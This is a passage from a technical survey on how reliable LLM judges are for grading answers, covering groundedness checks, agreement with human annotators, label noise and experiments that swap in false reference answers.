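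The 15% is a worst case because Chen and colleagues chose the most misleading passage for each question. They also didn't test the model without a passage, so it isn't clear how many questions it would have answered correctly on its own. In a milder test, they had a language model alter 2,250 passages, for example by swapping a name or shifting a date. Accuracy fell from 84.9% with the original passages to 63.0% with the altered ones, some of which still contained other evidence for the right answer.

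A prompt that told the model to compare the passage with its own belief and resolve any conflict raised accuracy to 62% on the misconceptions and 78.1% on the altered passages, but lowered it to 67.2% on the original passages.

None of these tests measures how often an ordinary search returns a false passage. The SimpleQA audits offer some indirect evidence, since they found many factual questions on which web pages disagree. In the Nixon example, two sites give different dates for the same event, so at least one is wrong, and an answer that repeated the wrong date would still be fully grounded in that site.

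### Legal sources that don't apply

A real and accurate source can still fail to justify an answer. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, give the example of someone who has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. An answer could say yes and cite Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A), which sets a 30-day limit for appeals. But the next paragraph, 4(a)(1)(B), allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. The 30-day answer would have been right if the opponent had been a private company.

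Groundedness relates a claim to a source, but Taranukhin and Shwartz argue that legal claims need a relation among three things, $W(c, a, k)$, where $c$ is the claim, $a$ is the legal authority and $k$ is the context, including the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the case. The authority must exist, support the claim, apply in that context, be current and have the legal status that the answer gives it. An order from a California trial court doesn't control a housing dispute in British Columbia, and a statute may no longer give the right deadline if the legislature has since amended it. A dissenting opinion isn't law, even though it is part of the court's published decision.

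In some of these failures, the cited source does not support the claim. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark of citations in Chinese legal research reports, includes a model-written report that cites Article 186 of China's Contract Law for the claim that a gift of real estate in a divorce agreement is exempt from the usual right to revoke gifts. Article 186 lets donors revoke gifts before the property is transferred, with a few exceptions that do not include gifts in divorce agreements. A judge could catch this error by reading the article carefully, without further information.

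Adding the facts of the case and the remaining rules to the source could fix some of the other failures in the same way. Taranukhin and Shwartz object that this presupposes the specialised legal knowledge that the check is supposed to verify. Their objection is not very convincing for the appeal deadline, because a judge model that had both paragraphs and knew who the parties were could work out the answer. It is stronger for a dissent or a repealed statute, because a quoted passage may not show that the court's majority rejected it or that the law has changed. Someone has to record the status and date of each source and give them to the judge model.

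Their own evidence is a demonstration using three answers they wrote by hand for each of six prompts. One answer states a general rule and cites a real, relevant source, one refuses or offers only a disclaimer, and one claims no more than the available authority supports. The first kind shows that a citation can be real and relevant and still fail the other conditions, but the exercise doesn't measure how often legal AI systems make such mistakes. They estimate that a first benchmark of 250 prompts would take 125 to 250 hours of expert work, and they accept that their case would weaken if the extra checks rarely changed the results of existing citation tests.

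## How well judges agree with human annotators, and which errors they miss

A judge can make mistakes even when the reference answer or source text is correct. To find out how often, researchers usually have people label a sample of answers and count how many of the judge's verdicts match those labels. Nearly all match for short answers with clear references. Agreement is much lower for summaries and other answers based on a source, partly because both judges and people miss errors.

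### Short answers

The highest agreement figure comes from comparing the judge with a program instead of people. In *KCSAT-ML*, Park, Kim and Kim (2026) tested models on mathematics problems from South Korea's college entrance exam and had GPT-5 decide whether each final answer equalled the reference answer. When the reference is a whole number, simple rules can make the same comparison. The rules extracted a final answer from 70,431 of 95,072 responses, and GPT-5 agreed with them on 99.31% of these. GPT-5 accepted 351 answers that the rules rejected, and rejected 132 that the rules accepted.

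Most of these 483 disagreements were probably not GPT-5's mistakes. On the 44,982 responses that contained only the final answer or put it in a marked box, GPT-5 and the rules disagreed only 20 times. The other 463 came from responses where the rules relied on a guess about which number was the answer, and sometimes picked an intermediate result from a long derivation. But the comparison covers only the answers that are easiest to judge. It leaves out 112 of the 339 problems, mostly those with fractions or algebraic expressions as answers, where a judge is most useful because the same value can be written in many ways.

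In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) compared a Gemini 2.5 Flash judge with two human annotators on 400 short answers from five datasets. The judge had passed half of these answers and failed the other half. It agreed with one annotator on 98.8% of the answers and with the other on 96.2%, while the annotators agreed with each other on 97.5%.

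The annotators disagreed most on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from more than one article. They agreed on 92.5% of those answers, compared with 98.8% on each of the two mathematics sets, and Chauhan and colleagues suspect that ambiguous reference answers explain the difference. The annotators agreed on all 80 SimpleQA answers, but the judge disagreed with them on two. Since there was no sign of ambiguity in that set, the judge was probably wrong on both.

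Agreement is lower when an answer has several parts. In *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) asked questions whose answers are lists of three to ten items, such as the Bruno Mars songs nominated for a particular award. A program paired the items in the model's list with similar items in the reference list, and the judge, GPT-OSS-120B, graded each pair separately. The judge agreed with human graders on 92.8% of 3,313 items. However, the models' scores suggest that roughly three quarters of the items were wrong, so a grader that marked every item wrong would have agreed with the humans on about three quarters of them. The judge's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.793. A simple word-overlap rule did only slightly worse, with 89.3% agreement and a kappa of 0.735.

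The judge was slightly stricter than the humans, especially on lists that call for details about each item. On those lists, the judge gave the models an average score of 0.160, and the humans gave them 0.185. On plain lists, the judge's average was 0.388 and the humans' was 0.406. Two graders have more small differences to disagree about when each item includes several details, such as a stadium's city, capacity, opening year and home team.

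Agreement is lowest for legal answers about a paragraph long. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) collected questions that people had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency about fire-safety law, and used the agency's official replies as reference answers. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was factually correct and complete enough compared with the official reply. It agreed with the human annotators in 88.3% of cases. In 10.8% it failed an answer that the annotators accepted, and in 0.9% it passed one that they rejected.

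The annotators accepted 72% of the answers, so the judge's false rejection rate was $10.8/72 = 15\%$ and its false acceptance rate was $0.9/28 \approx 3\%$. As a result, the judge gave the model a score of about 62% instead of 72%. The yes-or-no judge in the FactForm comparison also leaned toward false rejections.

Chae and colleagues found that many of the false rejections involved short official replies. The judge treated the reply as the only standard and marked answers down for containing more specific detail. It also failed some answers that were consistent with the reply but less specific. The annotators also had the relevant legal provisions, which the judge didn't, so they could see that these differences were harmless. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the judge's lack of those provisions rather than from misreading. The few false acceptances included generic answers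 that left out a body they needed to name, such as the Ministry of National Defense.

| Judge | Answers | Compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Whole numbers | Fixed rules | 99.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Short facts and mathematics | Two annotators | 98.8% and 96.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Items in lists | Human graders | 92.8% |
| GPT-4o | Replies to legal questions | Human annotators | 88.3% |

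Agreement falls as the reference leaves more to the grader's judgement. A whole number leaves nothing to decide, but for a legal reply the grader has to decide which details the answer needs, whether an extra detail is a contradiction or a harmless addition, and how vague is too vague. The table alone can't prove this, since each study used a different judge. But the HotpotQA result also suggests this, and it came from the same judge and annotators as the results for the other datasets.

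### Answers checked against a source

A judge can agree with people nearly all the time and still be useless for finding errors. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) reports a check of a judge on 105 responses from recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The judge had to decide, among other things, whether each response was a "faithful description". It passed all 105, including the only three with inaccuracies. It therefore matched the researchers' own labels on 102 responses (97%), but its balanced accuracy was only 0.5. Three inaccurate responses are far too few to estimate how often the judge misses errors, and random samples of this size will contain even fewer as models improve.

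Studies of source checks tend to use test sets with many bad answers and to report balanced accuracy. Tamber and colleagues, who built the FaithJudge system for Vectara's newer leaderboard, compared detectors on four sets of human-labelled summaries. AggreFact contains summaries from older models such as BART and T5. RAGTruth, FaithBench and TofuEval-MeetingBank, which covers meetings, contain summaries from chat models. To make FaithBench hard, its makers picked the 75 articles whose summaries existing detectors disagreed on most, and annotators labelled ten summaries of each article, each from a different model.

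The judges were first tested "zero-shot", with instructions, the source and the summary but no worked examples. GPT-4o had the best average balanced accuracy over the four datasets, at 77.4%. On FaithBench, the best was OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, at 68.8%. GPT-4o scored 62.5% there with the prompt that had given it the best average, but this figure is slightly biased against it because GPT-4o was used with the same prompt to help pick FaithBench's difficult articles.

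Splitting the summaries into claims did not help the stronger judges. GPT-4o averaged 73.0% when it checked a list of claims and about 77% when it read whole summaries. Jacovi and colleagues had found the opposite for long responses, where checking sentence by sentence made GPT-4o far better at catching ungrounded ones. A single bad claim is easier to notice in a short summary, and splitting can introduce errors of its own. The two studies also used different prompts, so it is hard to say which of these factors matters most.

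### What FaithJudge adds, and what it still misses

For each FaithBench summary, FaithJudge includes in the judge's prompt the nine other summaries of the same article, along with the hallucinations that human annotators marked in them and the related parts of the source. This raised o3-mini's balanced accuracy from 68.8% at best to 84.0%. A majority vote of several models with the same annotations reached only 80–81%.

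The gain is large, probably because different models tend to make the same mistakes when summarising the same article. If three models have confused two people with the same surname, the judge can see this in the annotations and look for the same error in a new summary. But the method only works for articles whose summaries people have already annotated. It suits a leaderboard, where every new model summarises the same articles, but not a company that wants to check answers about new documents.

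FaithBench gives each summary one of four labels. A summary is "unwanted" if it contains contradictory or unsupported information, and "benign" if it adds information that is missing from the article but supported by world knowledge. It is "questionable" if the annotators found it unclear, and otherwise "consistent". The table shows how FaithJudge classified the summaries in each group.

| Human label | Passed | Flagged | Share flagged |
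|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 176 | 27 | 13% |
| Benign | 50 | 34 | 40% |
| Questionable | 29 | 38 | 57% |
| Unwanted | 74 | 322 | 81% |

So 74 of the 396 summaries with unwanted errors passed, and 27 of the 203 consistent ones were flagged. The 84% is the mean of 322/396 and 176/203, and it leaves out the 151 benign and questionable summaries, a fifth of the total. The original FaithBench scoring counted benign summaries as good and questionable ones as bad. On that basis the same verdicts would have a balanced accuracy of about 78%:

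$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{322+38}{463} + \frac{176+50}{287}\right) \approx 0.78.$$

Under a strict definition of groundedness, a benign addition is an unsupported claim. If all summaries except the consistent ones count as bad, FaithJudge scores about 79%. It is better than the zero-shot judges, but leaving out the cases that people found hardest to classify raises its score by five or six points.

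Tamber and colleagues also asked the judge to label summaries "consistent", "benign" (containing a harmless addition) or "unwanted". Even with annotated examples, it recognised only 10 of the 84 benign summaries. It labelled 51 "consistent", as if nothing had been added, and 23 "unwanted".

### Results for newer judges

GPT-4o and o3-mini are now old models. Newer judges do better in some respects, but their results don't show that the problem is gone.

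LLM-AggreFact, a common test, combines human-labelled pairs of documents and claims from eleven datasets and scores a checker by its average balanced accuracy across them (*GauntletScore*, 2026). *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested a frontier model on 495 of these claims at low and high reasoning effort. The higher effort barely changed balanced accuracy, which was 73.8% at low effort and 74.1% at high effort. The model wrongly accepted 14.1% of the unsupported claims at low effort and 13.1% at high effort.

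The frontier model catches 87% of the unsupported claims but has a balanced accuracy of only 74%, so it must be rejecting many supported ones. The share is nearly four in ten, though this is a rough estimate because the balanced accuracy is averaged over datasets. The absolute scores also call for caution, because the small trained checker MiniCheck got 61.6% when Do Rosario and Atef ran it on the same claims, compared with its published score of 75.0% on the test set. Either these claims are harder than usual or something in the setup lowered the scores, and the frontier model's 74% may be too low for the same reason.

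The judges that Google chose for version 2 of FACTS Grounding had similar balanced accuracies. The table lists them with the others and includes the legal judge for comparison.

| Judge | What it checked | Bad answers passed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Legal answers, against a reference | 3% | 91% |
| o3-mini with annotated examples | FaithBench summaries | 19% | 84% |
| Frontier model of 2026, high effort | LLM-AggreFact claims | 13% | 74% |
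| GPT-5 | FACTS Grounding responses | 32% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | FACTS Grounding responses | 51% | 66% |

The rows come from different texts with different labels, so we can't use them to rank the judges. They show that two judges with similar balanced accuracy can suit different uses. The 2026 frontier model lets through far fewer unsupported claims than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it seems to raise many more false alarms. It might therefore be the better choice for screening medical answers, though neither judge might suit someone comparing two chatbots.

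Strong judges can also disagree sharply about the same texts. In *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the same 1,000 summaries from a small model. Claude found hallucinations in 25.5% of them and GPT-5.2 found none. Five annotators then looked at 100 summaries on which the judges disagreed, and they sided with Claude in 84% of cases and with GPT-5.2 in 38%. These percentages add up to more than 100%, so the annotators can't simply have been choosing between the two verdicts. GPT-5.2 tended to give high faithfulness scores even to summaries with minor factual errors.

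Detectors that score close to 100% have usually been tested on planted errors. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on HaluEval, a dataset in which a model was told to write the hallucinations. The classifier reached an F1 score of 99.6%. The same kind of classifier reached only 66–69% on two datasets with errors that models had made by accident. Planted errors apparently have a recognisable style that makes them easier to detect than natural errors, which blend in with the correct text around them.

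### Which unsupported claims get through

A single verdict on a summary doesn't show which errors a judge missed. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) prompted four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 405B, to list every error in a summary. In one of their examples, a complete list would include two errors. The summary states that Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin were both 39 and landed on the Moon on 16 July 1969, but the source gives Armstrong's age as 38 and 16 July as the launch date, with the landing four days later.

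The test set has 1,405 summaries, and the best model's F1 score was 0.67. If its precision and recall were equal, the model would miss a third of the errors, and a third of the errors it reported would be false alarms. Results tended to be worse when models were asked to decide whether a summary had any errors before listing them, because they too often decided there were none.

In many of the false alarms, the models flagged a summary for leaving something out, although they had been instructed to check only the facts in it. Other judges make the opposite mistake and ignore important omissions. Both mistakes happen because models don't reliably keep to the task they were given, which determines whether a missing detail counts as an error.

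The missed errors are more worrying. Peisakhovsky and colleagues found that the models struggled most with details that are true but absent from the source. A model with knowledge of the subject accepts such details as correct. The test set has many of them. One source refers to two footballers as Platt and Thomson, and the summary adds their first names. Another reports that a darts player won a world title, and the summary adds the name of the organisation and the losing finalist's nationality.

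FaithJudge shows a similar pattern. It passed 60% of the benign summaries, whose additions are supported by world knowledge, but only 19% of the unwanted ones. This is weaker evidence, because the examples in its prompt label such additions as benign, so it may just have been following the annotators. The measurements show that judges let many true but unsupported details through. The usual explanation is that the judge recognises the detail from its training and stops looking for it in the source, but this is inferred from the pattern. A proper test would change what the judge reads while keeping the answer the same.

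There is also good evidence that a judge can miss one bad sentence among many good ones. One sign is that GPT-4o did better when it checked long responses sentence by sentence. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran found the same problem with lists. Grading a whole list at once matched human grades poorly, and they report that a judge tends to accept a list if most of its items look plausible, so they grade the items separately.

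Judges also seem likely to miss two other kinds of error, though the evidence comes more from examples than from measured rates. One is an inference that the source doesn't fully support. A source in the test set reports that a man was attacked outside a bank and that police arrested two men on suspicion of murder. The summary says he was stabbed, but the source is also consistent with a beating.

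The other kind of error is a dropped or strengthened qualifier. In another example, a company sells more than 250,000 units and the summary changes this to a "record number of sales". An answer that left "residents" out of the museum's free-entry offer would have the same problem. Judges may easily miss such errors because the sentence shares nearly all its words with the source and differs only in a detail that readers tend to skim over. This explanation is conjecture, and confirming it would take a count of misses by type.

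These figures all come from ordinary model answers and don't cover answers written to trick the judge into passing them.

### How good are the human labels?

Everything so far treats the human labels as correct, but Peisakhovsky and colleagues noticed that annotators often left errors out. They were building their test set from DeFacto, an older dataset in which annotators had explained what was wrong with each summary. To find the missing errors, they had a language model suggest as many as it could, then decided themselves which were real.

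This raised the number of known errors from 1,627 to 2,131. Of 500 summaries that the original annotators had labelled consistent, 128 turned out to contain errors. Peisakhovsky and colleagues dropped another 181 summaries because they couldn't decide whether a suggested error was a real error. When two of them labelled the same 150 examples, they agreed on 88%.

Labels like the original ones put a ceiling on any judge's score. Suppose a perfect judge is tested on a dataset in which 26% of the summaries labelled good are actually bad, and the summaries labelled bad are all bad. The judge flags every bad summary, including the mislabelled ones, so it appears to pass only 74% of the good ones. Its balanced accuracy comes out at

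$$\frac{1 + 0.744}{2} \approx 0.87.$$

A more careless judge that overlooked the same errors as the annotators would score higher.

A paper from August 2026 suggests why people miss so many errors. Most datasets define a summary as faithful only if the source supports every sentence, but ask annotators for just one label for the whole summary. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether the labels follow the definition. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the source supports sentence $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The strict rule gives a summary of $n$ sentences the label

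$$\min(s_1, \dots, s_n),$$

which is 0 as soon as one sentence fails. An annotator who goes by overall impression will behave more like the mean, $(s_1 + \dots + s_n)/n$. For a summary with one bad sentence out of three, the minimum is 0 and the mean is 0.67, which an annotator might well round up to "faithful".

The individual sentences had no human labels, so Zhang and colleagues used five open-weight language models to label them, then checked whether the mean or the minimum of those labels came closer to the human label for the whole summary. The mean came closer for all five models on two of the four datasets, and for three of the five on the other two. The correlations were weak, however. On the AggreFact summaries that are not from CNN and the Daily Mail, the largest model's sentence labels had a correlation with the human labels of 0.24 using the mean and 0.19 using the minimum. Noisy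 sentence labels also bias the comparison toward the mean, because one wrong label can flip the minimum while hardly moving the mean. Zhang and colleagues checked a sample by hand and calculated that the models' error rates were low enough for their conclusion to hold.

Their manual review is easier to interpret. In the same part of AggreFact, all five models had flagged at least one sentence in 40% of the summaries that people had labelled faithful. An annotator reread 28 flagged sentences from up to 25 of these summaries and confirmed that 22 were unsupported. This suggests that roughly 30% of the "faithful" summaries there contain an error, close to the 26% in DeFacto. In the other two sets of human-labelled summaries, the models agreed on a suspicious sentence in only 2% and 7% of those labelled faithful.

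The fourth dataset, HaluEval, gave the clearest statistical result but is the least relevant. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues list it among the benchmarks without human-verified labels. Its results can show that some summaries labelled good contain errors, but they provide little evidence of how annotators think.

These findings change how to read the results for newer judges. The frontier model that Do Rosario and Atef tested seemed to reject nearly four in ten claims labeled as supported in LLM-AggreFact, which includes the AggreFact summaries. Some of those rejections may have been correct. Finding out how many would require rechecking the rejected claims, because an overly strict judge and a judge more careful than the annotators produce the same disagreements.

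Better labels are possible but expensive. For the TRIVIA+ dataset, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues had up to six people label each answer, sentence by sentence. The source texts average about 9,300 characters, and the longest has 94,000. Annotators have to read the whole text to confirm that a claim appears nowhere in it, so a tired annotator may accept a plausible sentence without checking it fully.

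### What agreement can prove

Agreement with human annotators shows that a judge can replace them for a particular comparison. The judge can then grade 100,000 benchmark answers for a few dollars and get about the same result as the annotators would. The evidence for this is strong for short answers with clear references.

Agreement between a judge and human annotators can't show that the judge's verdicts are true if both read the same text, as in Chauhan and colleagues' study. A wrong reference answer then misleads both and adds to their agreement. Annotators have to look up the facts to expose such errors, as they did for Feng and colleagues.

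Agreement also doesn't reveal errors that both people and judges overlook. Suppose 10 of 100 summaries contain one bad sentence each, and the annotators and the judge all go by overall impression and pass every summary. They agree perfectly but find none of the errors. Zhang and colleagues point out that ranking judges by their agreement with such labels can put a judge that averages over a summary's sentences ahead of one that fails a summary for a single bad sentence. Annotators have to label each sentence separately to tell the two judges apart.

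## Experiments that remove or falsify the reference answer

A judge that passes a correct answer may have compared it with the reference, or it may have relied on what it learned in training. Both lead to the same verdict, so the judge's agreement with annotators doesn't show which one happened. Researchers can tell which by keeping the candidate answer the same and either removing the reference or replacing it with a false one.

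### What a judge loses without a reference

For *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues had finance professionals write 160 difficult questions with worked answers, which took about an hour each. They added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, whose reference answers had been written by GPT-4. Of those 40 references, 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning, so the researchers corrected them. Six models answered all 200 questions, and experts graded each of the 1,200 responses three times. The analysis excludes the 14% of responses on which the experts reached no clear verdict.

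Five of the six models then graded each response with no reference, with the judge's own answer as the reference, or with the human-written reference. The table shows three judges' agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa and split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly as a candidate.

| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
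|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

On questions GPT-4o couldn't answer, its verdicts without a reference were barely better than chance. Having it write its own reference first didn't help, because it then judged responses against its own wrong answer. Kappa depends on the mix of right and wrong responses, so comparing figures within a row is safer than comparing them between rows.

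The judges also did an easier task, choosing the correct response from a pair. Without a reference, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.78 on questions it could answer and 0.30 on the others. The human reference raised these to 0.92 and 0.83.

A good reference can make up for a weaker judge. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.54 and 0.56 with the human reference, while GPT-4o scored 0.46 and 0.16 without one. This comparison is rough because the two judges failed different questions. However, Krumdick and colleagues report that Qwen with references can also beat GPT-4o without them on the same responses.

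The correctness of the reference matters most. On the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges' overall kappa was 0.69 when they were given human references and 0.61 when they were given GPT-4o's answers, which experts had confirmed. It was 0.46 with no reference, 0.50 with a reference from another question, and 0.21 with a human reference edited to be wrong. A team could therefore save effort by having a model draft the references, as long as a person checks them.

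Without a reference, judges mostly err by being too generous. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) tested this in three languages, varying whether the prompt contained a reference and where it appeared. Judges without a reference tended to accept wrong answers, and adding one reversed up to 85% of a judge's verdicts in some settings. On a subset with human labels, the new verdicts generally matched the human ones. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes a similar problem with 12 judges that rated responses on a scale. Their ratings clustered near the top because most responses look good in isolation.

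An example in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* shows how confident such a judge can be. Asked who voices Jack Kahuna Laguna in *SpongeBob SquarePants*, a model answered Steve Carell. The judge, Qwen3-14B, accepted this as "a well-documented fact". It reversed its verdict after a web search showed that Johnny Depp voiced the character.

Newer judges do very well when they have the reference. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on 4,530 answers about perovskite solar cells, using computed values as the standard. With the reference, Claude Opus 5.5 gave the right verdict on 99.4% of answers and Qwen3-8B on 85.0%. Without it, Qwen3-8B fell to 49.2%. The published error rates imply that only about a fifth of the answers were correct, so a judge that marked every answer wrong would have been right about 80% of the time. Qwen3-8B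 must therefore have marked at least 38% of the wrong answers correct when it had no reference.

### The swapped-reference experiment

These results show that judges need a reference, but not whether they always follow it. Lee and colleagues tested this in January 2026 by replacing correct references with false ones. They used 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open, PopQA and SciQ (school science), and 452 from FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time. Thirteen judges graded the answers with the SimpleQA prompt.

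Each question has an original reference $r^o$ and a swapped reference $r^s$. GPT-4o wrote a one-sentence candidate answer to match each reference, $c^o$ for $r^o$ and $c^s$ for $r^s$, so there are four pairings of reference and candidate. For example, when the question is how many University of California schools there are, the original reference is 10 and the swapped one is 126.

| Reference | Answer: 10 campuses | Answer: 126 schools |
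|---|---|---|
| 10 (original) | should pass | should fail |
| 126 (swapped) | should fail | should pass |

Let $\mathrm{ACC}^o$ be the share of correct verdicts in the first row, over all questions, and $\mathrm{ACC}^s$ the share in the second. Lee and colleagues measure a judge's sensitivity to the swap by the difference,

$$\mathrm{RPAG} = \mathrm{ACC}^o - \mathrm{ACC}^s,$$

which they call the reference-polarity accuracy gap. A judge that always follows the reference has a gap of zero. One that ignores the reference and grades by the true answer scores 100% in the first row and 0% in the second. One that fails every answer once the reference is false scores 50% in the second row.

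A random swap replaces the reference with another answer of the same type, such as a number or a person, from the same dataset. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 writes a believable wrong answer to use as the reference. For example, it changed "volcanoes" to "glaciers" in the reference answer to a question about what makes up Iceland. The table shows results for random swaps on SciQ, in percent. The last two columns come from a separate breakdown, so they don't always match the accuracy figures exactly.

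| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Swapped reference: matching answers passed | Swapped reference: true answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 14.0 | 14.5 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 14.7 | 16.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 30.3 | 57.9 |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning | 98.3 | 58.3 | 92.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning | 99.0 | 85.2 | 94.4 | 25.4 |
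| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 98.8 | 8.2 |

The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B, which works through a problem at length before it answers, has a gap of 14 points, compared with 49 for the ordinary version.

GPT-4o's accuracy was near 50%, but the last two columns show a consistent pattern rather than guessing. It failed most answers that matched the false reference and most true answers, because the true ones didn't match. In effect, an answer had to agree with both the reference and GPT-4o's own knowledge to pass. The small reasoning model usually passed an answer that agreed with either the reference or its own knowledge. Llama-3.3-70B came closest to ignoring the reference, passing true answers more often than answers that matched it.

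SciQ with random swaps is the hardest condition for most judges. With plausible swaps on SciQ, GPT-4o's accuracy fell 22 points, from 99.1% to 77.1%. On PopQA, random swaps lowered its accuracy by 27 points. Most PopQA questions are "who" questions, so a random replacement is usually still a person's name and the answer still makes sense. Mistakes in real answer keys are more likely to resemble the plausible swaps than random ones such as the claim of 126 campuses, so a judge would probably override fewer of them than the headline figures suggest.

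### The evidence that stored knowledge is the cause

Lee and colleagues attribute the failures to the judges' parametric knowledge, meaning what they learned in training. To test this, they found questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the original reference, and used the judge's answer as the swapped reference. On NQ-Open the gap almost disappeared, so the judges could compare an answer with a swapped reference when that reference agreed with what they had learned.

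This test supports the explanation less clearly than it seems to. In these cases it is the original reference that contradicts the judge's knowledge, so accuracy with that reference should have dropped, making the gap negative. Instead, accuracy was about the same with both references, presumably because the judges had low confidence in their own answers to these questions, which were difficult for them.

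In a second, more convincing test, Lee and colleagues replaced people's names with either very famous or obscure ones, chosen by Wikipedia page views. In one false reference, Dwayne Johnson played the Elephant Man; in another, the little-known Jeong Ji-u is a politician's father. Both kinds of swap produce a sensible sentence about a person, but every judge had a larger gap with the famous names. This is because a judge has learned much more information that could contradict a false claim about Dwayne Johnson than one about someone obscure.

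The judges also overrode references less often on FreshQA's fast-changing facts than on facts that never change. This fits the same explanation, because a model is less likely to have learned a firm answer to a question whose answer keeps changing.

Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which GPT-4o had accepted an answer matching the false reference under the standard prompt but rejected it when told to reason step by step. In all 50, GPT-4o's written reasoning relied on outside knowledge. In one case, the reference named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. GPT-4o wrote that the reference was incorrect, named Shere Khan instead, and marked the matching answer wrong. These cases illustrate how GPT-4o can override a reference with its own knowledge, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does so, because Lee and colleagues chose them for their changed verdicts.

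*Judges Follow the Reference* (October 2026) tested judges on tool calls, in which a model fills in the values that an outside program needs. The right value depends on the task, so general knowledge should help little. The experiment replaced the correct value in the reference with a wrong one. On two of three benchmarks, all four judges followed the change, accepting 20 to 58 percentage points more of the wrong values and 15 to 57 points fewer of the correct ones. Acceptance fell by 11 to 54 points even among correct values that a judge had accepted without a reference, so a false reference can mislead a judge that would otherwise have been right.

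### Do more capable judges follow the reference?

Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capacity doesn't solve the problem, which they call a fundamental limitation of current judges. This is true of model size among their ordinary judges. On SciQ with random swaps, larger models did worse: the gap was 42 points for Qwen-2.5-7B, 49 for the 32B version and 58 for the 72B version. A larger model has learned more facts that can conflict with the reference.

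Among reasoning models, by contrast, the larger version of Qwen-3 had a smaller gap than the small one, at 14 points against 40. GPT-5's gap was 2.3 points on SciQ with random swaps and at most 2.8 on any dataset. GPT-4.1, the non-reasoning model closest to it in age, had a gap of 41 points on SciQ. The claim that judges can't reliably follow a false reference therefore holds for many non-reasoning models from 2024 and 2025, but not for GPT-5.

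Asking an ordinary model to write out its reasoning doesn't have the same effect as training a model to reason. It raised GPT-4o's gap on SciQ from 48.7 to 66.2 points with random swaps, but lowered it from 22.0 to 17.8 with plausible ones. Telling the model to base its verdict solely on the reference reduced the random-swap gap to 34.1 points, while worked examples of swapped references left it almost unchanged at 49.2.

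### Is overriding a false reference a mistake?

Under the rules of the test, a judge that overrides the reference answer is making an error, and some tests depend on those rules because they use invented facts on purpose. The judge's knowledge may also be out of date. If a museum gets a new director and the benchmark's makers update the reference, a judge that learned the old name in training may reject every answer that gives the new one. If the judge overrides some references, a system that shares the judge's misconceptions also gains an unearned advantage over one that doesn't.

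But a judge is sometimes right to override the reference. The audits described earlier found faults in 3% to 42% of a benchmark's items. When Krumdick and colleagues deliberately gave judges wrong references, some judges noticed the error and graded the response correctly, though most of the passing grades came from simple mistakes, such as claiming that the reference and the response agreed.

In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), a manual check of 30 verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Flash found one in which the judge had ignored the reference, though no one had planted an error in it. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the reference was based on reading this as asking who played the girl in the 2003 film. The candidate answer was that the boy and girl have no names. Gemini passed it, which seems fair because asking for the names is the more obvious reading, but the verdict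 was an error under the rules of the test.

Overriding a false reference does little good if the judge can only answer "correct" or "incorrect". In the SciQ experiment, GPT-4o usually marked the answer that matched the false reference incorrect, but it marked the true answer incorrect just as often. A system would usually lose the point whichever of the two it gave, and the score would not show that the reference was wrong.

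A better pipeline would record the judge's own answer separately from its grade of the candidate answer. The judge would first answer the question, or look it up, in a call that doesn't include the reference. A second call would compare the candidate answer only with the reference, and that comparison would determine the score. People would check any reference that disagreed with the judge's answer from the first call. If they changed a reference, the pipeline would regrade every system on that question.

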